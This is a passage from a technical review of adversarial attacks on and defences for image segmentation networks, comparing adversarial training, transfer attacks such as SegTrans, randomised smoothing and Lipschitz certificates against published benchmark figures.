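With box prompts, the defence lowers clean mIoU by 6 points on PASCAL VOC and by 20 on SA-1B, the kind of data SAM was built for. The alternatives lower it further. Retraining nearly all the weights on the same attacked images left a clean mIoU of 38.2% on PASCAL VOC and 8.6% on SA-1B, and hardly improved robustness. Limiting the number of trainable parameters clearly protects SAM's original abilities, and it also speeds up adaptation from 3.3 to 11.5 images per second.

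A point on a dog's ear could mean the ear or the whole dog, and training on PASCAL VOC masks probably teaches the network to return the whole object. This may explain why scores with point prompts rose on clean images. Some of the 21 points gained under the point-prompt attack may also come from this adaptation to the dataset instead of from robustness. This adaptation cannot explain the gain on SA-1B, where the clean scores fell but the score under the cross-prompt attack rose by 28 points.

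The attack is also weak by the standards of semantic segmentation, despite its large radius. At 8/255, it succeeded on only 30.3% of PASCAL VOC images against the undefended SAM. An attack counted as successful if the mask overlapped the clean prediction by less than half for both prompts. A twenty-step attack at that radius reduces the performance of almost every ordinary semantic segmentation network to near zero. Long and colleagues had the harder task of fooling two kinds of prompt at once, but because their attack often fails even without a defense, it is weak evidence of how robust a defended network is.

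A more serious doubt is whether the perturbations were computed against the modified network. Long and colleagues describe training and testing on "adversarial datasets", but do not say that they recomputed the perturbations after changing the 512 values. If they computed them once on the original SAM, the method is not adversarial training in the usual sense, which requires new examples computed against the current network. The test would then be a transfer attack, which can greatly overstate robustness. Perturbations from an ordinary Segmenter hardly affected Croce and colleagues' robust Segmenter, but an attack using the robust model's own gradients cut its accuracy by more than half. An attacker who has Robust SAM's weights can compute new perturbations in the same 20 steps, and the 35.0% on PASCAL VOC could drop substantially.

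## Does the robustness extend to attacks not used in training?

Adversarial training prepares a network for one kind of perturbation. In most work on segmentation, this is a change of at most 4 or 8 levels to each colour value, computed from the network's own gradient. A real attacker could make larger changes, compute the perturbation on a different network, or drastically change only a small part of the image.

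### Larger radii

Croce and colleagues trained their robustly initialised networks at a radius of 4/255 and also attacked them at two and three times that radius. The table gives the mIoU (%) under SEA, their ensemble of three attacks.

| Network and dataset | Clean | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet, PASCAL VOC | 68.9 | 47.7 | 11.2 | 1.4 |
| UPerNet (tiny), PASCAL VOC | 75.2 | 64.9 | 34.6 | 5.5 |
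| UPerNet (small), PASCAL VOC | 76.6 | 66.0 | 36.4 | 6.2 |
| UPerNet (tiny), ADE20K | 31.7 | 17.2 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
| Segmenter, ADE20K | 28.7 | 14.9 | 5.3 | 1.1 |

At 8/255, the two PASCAL VOC UPerNets keep just under half of their clean mIoU, while the PSPNet and both ADE20K networks keep less than a fifth. At 12/255, almost no mIoU is left. The PSPNet scores 1.4%, less than the 3.5% that labelling every pixel "background" would score.

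The decline is still far slower than without adversarial training. An ordinarily trained UPerNet already falls to 0.6% at 1/255. Croce and colleagues did not train any network at a larger radius, so their results don't show how much of the loss at 8/255 such training would prevent, or how much it would lower performance on clean images.

### Perturbations computed on another network

An attacker without the network's weights can still use a transfer attack, which computes the perturbation on a substitute network. A reliable direct attack, computed on the network itself, should do at least as much damage, so transfer attacks are mainly useful in an evaluation for detecting a faulty direct test.

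The original DDC-AT experiments contain such a warning. Xu and colleagues attacked PSPNets with perturbations generated on adversarially trained DeepLabv3s, and vice versa. The table compares the resulting mIoU (%) on PASCAL VOC with the mIoU under direct attacks of the same length.

| Target | Direct, 2 steps | Transferred, 2 steps | Direct, 6 steps | Transferred, 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
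| PSPNet, ordinary | 18.9 | 24.0 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| PSPNet, half-adversarial baseline | 68.1 | 56.5 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| PSPNet, DDC-AT | 75.6 | 61.5 | 33.8 | 46.1 |
| DeepLabv3, ordinary | 19.6 | 24.6 | 5.5 | 7.0 |
| DeepLabv3, half-adversarial baseline | 62.4 | 51.8 | 28.8 | 45.0 |
| DeepLabv3, DDC-AT | 69.9 | 60.4 | 32.3 | 46.0 |

On the ordinary networks, the direct attack does more damage than the transfer attack at both lengths, as expected. On the four adversarially trained networks, the two-step transfer attack lowers mIoU by roughly 10 to 14 points more than the direct one. For the first two steps, another network's gradient worked better than the target's own, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

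DDC-AT's score of 46% after six steps of a transferred attack is not evidence of robustness either. Gu and colleagues attacked the released DDC-AT DeepLabv3 with perturbations computed on a PSPNet trained with PGD3-AT. After 100 steps, the DeepLabv3 scored 14.9% under PGD and 11.9% under SegPGD. The two papers used different substitute models, but the 46% is probably higher in large part because the attack stopped early.

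Even a long transfer attack can make a network look more robust than it is, because the perturbation is optimized for a different network. On Croce and colleagues' robust Segmenter for ADE20K, the gap between transferred and direct attacks is wider at 12/255 than at 8/255. At 12/255, perturbations from another adversarially trained Segmenter left 57.4% of pixels correct, while the direct attack, SEA, left 8.9%.

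### SegTrans

Newer transfer attacks try to make the perturbation depend less on the substitute. Song, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *SegTrans*, argue that a segmentation network can correct an attacked object from its surroundings, for example a motorcycle from its rider. Their attack therefore hides most of the image while it computes the gradient. It divides the image into 16 cells, keeps one random patch in each and blacks out the rest. With five such masks $m_j$ per step, it raises

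$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} L\big(\theta,\,(x+\delta)\odot m_j,\,y\big),$$

where ⊙ multiplies each colour value by the mask's one or zero.

Song and colleagues tested SegTrans at 8/255 on undefended FCN, PSPNet, DeepLabV1 and DeepLabV3+ networks with three backbones. On PASCAL VOC, SegTrans perturbations computed on a substitute FCN lowered a DeepLabV3+ network's mIoU from 75.6% to 13.0%. PGD lowered it to 37.7%, and EBAD, an earlier attack that uses several substitutes at once, lowered it to 25.7%. Over 12 combinations of target, substitute and dataset, SegTrans lowered mIoU by an average of 8.5 points more than EBAD.

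Part of this lead may come from larger perturbations. Song and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is $20\log_{10}(255/r)$ for a root-mean-square change of $r$ levels. SegTrans has a ratio of 30.6, so its $r$ is about 7.5, close to the 8 levels allowed. PGD and EBAD have ratios near 37.7, which gives an $r$ of about 3.3. MI-FGSM, an older attack from image classification, has an $r$ of about 6.2 and left the same DeepLabV3+ with 24.5%. SegTrans is still much stronger than MI-FGSM, but the three attacks it beats by the most on this network all have an $r$ below 4 levels.

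Song and colleagues also attacked DeepLabV3+ networks adversarially trained with FGSM and SegPGD. They report that mIoU under attack stayed below 40%, and conclude that SegTrans remains effective against defended networks. They did not test a robustly initialised network, so it is unclear whether SegTrans would damage such a network more than the transfer attacks Croce and colleagues tried.

### ℓ2 perturbations, patches and corruptions

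The ℓ2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared changes. Bounding it limits the total change but lets the attacker concentrate that change in a few values. Robustness at an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 covers every perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of up to 4/255, because no single value can change by more than the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ2 limit of 4/255 is very small, enough to move one colour value by four levels.

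Xu and colleagues, and later Gu and colleagues, tested their networks with an ℓ2 version of BIM. In the first paper, three steps lowered the mIoU of a PSPNet on PASCAL VOC to 15.7% with ordinary training, 36.4% with the half-adversarial baseline and 37.1% with DDC-AT. The paper gives the radius as 0.03 × 255. If this limited the change to the whole image, a single colour value could move by 7.65 levels only if no other value changed. Such a small change is very unlikely to lower an ordinary network's mIoU by 61 points in three steps, so the program probably measured the radius differently.

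The ℓ2 attack used by Gu and colleagues also seems weak. On Cityscapes, their PSPNet scored 32.2% under this attack when trained with PGD3-AT and 27.9% when trained with PGD7-AT. Under a longer attack, 100 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, the ranking reversed, and the same networks scored 4.0% and 22.8%. Croce and colleagues tested only ℓ∞ perturbations.

None of these three groups tested printed patches, although driving systems could meet them on real streets. A patch covers a small part of the image but can change the colours there by up to 255 levels, far outside the radius used in training. The three groups also report no tests on common corruptions such as fog, blur or sensor noise. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* measures robustness to corruptions, but nearly all of the networks it tests were trained without adversarial examples. The ℓ∞ scores of adversarially trained networks therefore do not show that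 these networks are robust to patches or bad weather.

### Randomised smoothing

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius can change a label. It holds even for attacks nobody has invented yet and doesn't depend on informative gradients. Certificates give a lower bound on robust accuracy, whereas attacks give an upper bound.

Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed for large image classifiers in 2019, obtains such a proof by adding noise. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value and returns the class that the network predicts most often over many noisy copies. If the attacker shifts the image by δ, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. When δ is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap so much that the winning class cannot lose many votes. If its probability was $p$, its probability after the shift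 is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|_2/\sigma\big),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The class keeps its majority as long as $\|\delta\|_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.

Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, adapted this to segmentation. Treating the whole label map as one class fails, because a single fluctuating pixel makes every noisy prediction different. Requiring a certificate for each pixel fails too, because one unstable pixel ruins the result for the whole image. Their method, SegCertify, instead lets the program abstain on unstable pixels. It sets a threshold τ, such as 0.75, and proceeds as follows:

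1. Segment 10 noisy copies of the image and take the most frequent class at each pixel as a guess.
2. Segment 100 new noisy copies and count the votes for the guessed class. New copies are necessary because the first ten are biased towards the guess they produced.
3. For each pixel, compute how likely so many votes would be if the true probability of the class were only τ.
4. Return the guessed class where this likelihood is low enough, and abstain elsewhere.

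All certified pixels then share the radius $R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this radius is 0.17 on a colour scale from 0 to 1.

The fourth step has to allow for the number of pixels. A Cityscapes image has 2,097,152 pixels, so if each test had an error rate of 0.1%, the program could wrongly certify about 2,100 of them. Fischer and colleagues want a 99.9% probability that the image contains no such error. The Bonferroni correction achieves this by setting each test's error rate to 0.001 divided by the number of pixels. With 100 copies and τ = 0.75, this raises the votes a pixel needs from 89 to 98.

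The main results use the Holm correction, which gives the same guarantee with fewer abstentions. It sorts the pixels by the strength of their evidence and divides 0.001 by the number of pixels still to be tested. Once about 77% of the pixels have passed, 97 votes are enough.

The guarantee is slightly weaker than Fischer and colleagues state. According to their theorem, a certified pixel's output stays the same throughout the radius, but smoothing only ensures that the class keeps more than half of the votes, and its share may fall below τ. An attacker within the radius therefore cannot make the true smoothed model, which the votes approximate, return a different class for the pixel. The attacker may still be able to make it abstain, which matters if the pixel shows a pedestrian in front of a car.

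### Lipschitz networks

SegCertify needs over a hundred passes through the network for every image. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid this by limiting how fast the network's output can change. A network $f$ is $L$-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2\le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

for every image and perturbation. They constrain each layer of a DeepLabV3-like network so that it cannot stretch distances, which keeps $L$ at 1 or below. Standard attention layers have no such limit, so the method excludes ordinary transformers.

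Computing the certificate then takes only one pass. Let $M_i$ be the gap between the two largest logits at a correctly labelled pixel $i$. The smallest output change that closes this gap lowers the larger logit and raises the other by $M_i/2$ each, so it has norm $M_i/\sqrt2$. The pixel is therefore safe up to the radius $R_i = M_i/(\sqrt2\,L)$.

The attacker must share one budget among all the pixels. To flip a set $S$ of them within an ℓ2 radius ε, the perturbation must satisfy

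$$\sum_{i\in S} R_i^2 \le \varepsilon^2.$$

The program sorts the pixels by $R_i$ and counts how many of the most fragile ones fit within the budget. For example, if every $R_i$ were 0.0005 and ε were 0.1, the attacker could flip at most 40,000 pixels, or 3.8% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes some perturbation can produce exactly the required change in the logits.

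### Radii, scores and running times

The next table converts each ℓ2 radius $R$ into the change it covers if every colour value moves by the same amount. For an image with $d$ colour values, this is $255R/\sqrt d$ levels on the 0–255 scale. The conversion assumes that colours in both papers range from 0 to 1. The last two rows come from Massena and colleagues, who count abstentions as errors.

| Method and dataset | ℓ2 radius | Every value changes by | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
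|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify, Cityscapes | 0.17 | 0.017 levels | 88% | 93 s |
| SegCertify, Cityscapes, reduced scale | 0.82 | 0.083 levels | 77% | 230 s |
| SegCertify, Pascal Context | 0.17 | 0.052 levels | 55% | 19 s |
| Lipschitz, Cityscapes | 0.17 | 0.024 levels | 77.3% | about 0.1 s |
| SegCertify, Cityscapes, 120 passes | 0.17 | 0.024 levels | 84.8% | 63 s |

These radii are very small compared with the perturbations used in ℓ∞ attacks. Changing every value in a full Cityscapes image by 8 levels gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 norm of 79, over 460 times the radius of 0.17. If the image file stores whole levels, this radius covers a one-level change to fewer than 1,900 of the 6.3 million colour values. It also covers a 43-level change to a single value, which an ℓ∞ test at 8/255 excludes because it limits each change to 8 levels. A certified accuracy of 88% at 0.17 and an accuracy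 of 72% under attack at 8/255 therefore measure different kinds of robustness and do not show which network is better.

The Lipschitz certificate is about 600 times faster than SegCertify on the same graphics processor, but SegCertify's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.17 is 7.5 points higher when it uses 120 passes. With 60 passes, its best certified accuracy falls to 38.9%, and much of this drop comes from having too few votes. At σ = 0.2, a radius of 0.17 requires τ = 0.80. If a class's true probability were only 0.80, it would still win all 60 votes about two times in a million. With a million pixels to test, that chance has to be below about one in a billion, so 60 votes are too few to certify a pixel at this setting. SegCertify has to use more noise to lower τ, and the network segments noisier images less well.

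Later smoothing methods mostly require more computation. Massena and colleagues report that LocalizedLP, which relies on distant pixels having little influence on each other, needs 153,600 noisy copies and 1,204 seconds per Cityscapes image. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) combines smoothing with image generators that can remove noise, and *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (2024) extends SegCertify to a hierarchy of classes.

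### The cost in accuracy

Both kinds of certificate require a specially trained network. Fischer and colleagues' ordinary network had a clean mIoU of 81% on Cityscapes at full scale. The version trained on noisy images had 57%, and SegCertify gave a certified mIoU of 59% at a radius of 0.17 while abstaining on 11% of pixels. Doubling the noise reduced the certified mIoU to 6%. Shrinking the noisy image to half size before segmenting it averaged out some of the noise and raised the certified mIoU to 54%.

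When Massena and colleagues trained for accuracy, the Lipschitz constraint lowered clean mIoU on Cityscapes from 64.6% to 51.8%. That network's predicted labels were too fragile to certify at useful radii, so the team trained the certified networks with a setting that trades accuracy for larger margins between the logits.

Pixel accuracy also makes the Lipschitz certificates look stronger than they are for small objects. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.1, the certified pixel accuracy on Cityscapes is 81.8%. But the IoU of the class "person", which is 47.4% on clean images, is guaranteed to be only 31.8% at a radius of 0.01 and 3.8% at 0.1, because the attacker can direct the whole perturbation at the few pixels that show people. On images of the bowel, where the network marks polyps, the certificate at 0.1 does not rule out an attack that hides 61% of the polyp pixels.

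The true worst case may be much better than these figures. Massena and colleagues attacked 500 photographs of cats and dogs with three existing methods and found that accuracy under attack stayed above the certified value, by a margin that grew with the radius. Some of that margin arises because the certificate is conservative. Some may arise because the attacks were weak, since they included PDPGD, one of the methods that did little damage to robust networks when Halmosi and colleagues tested them.
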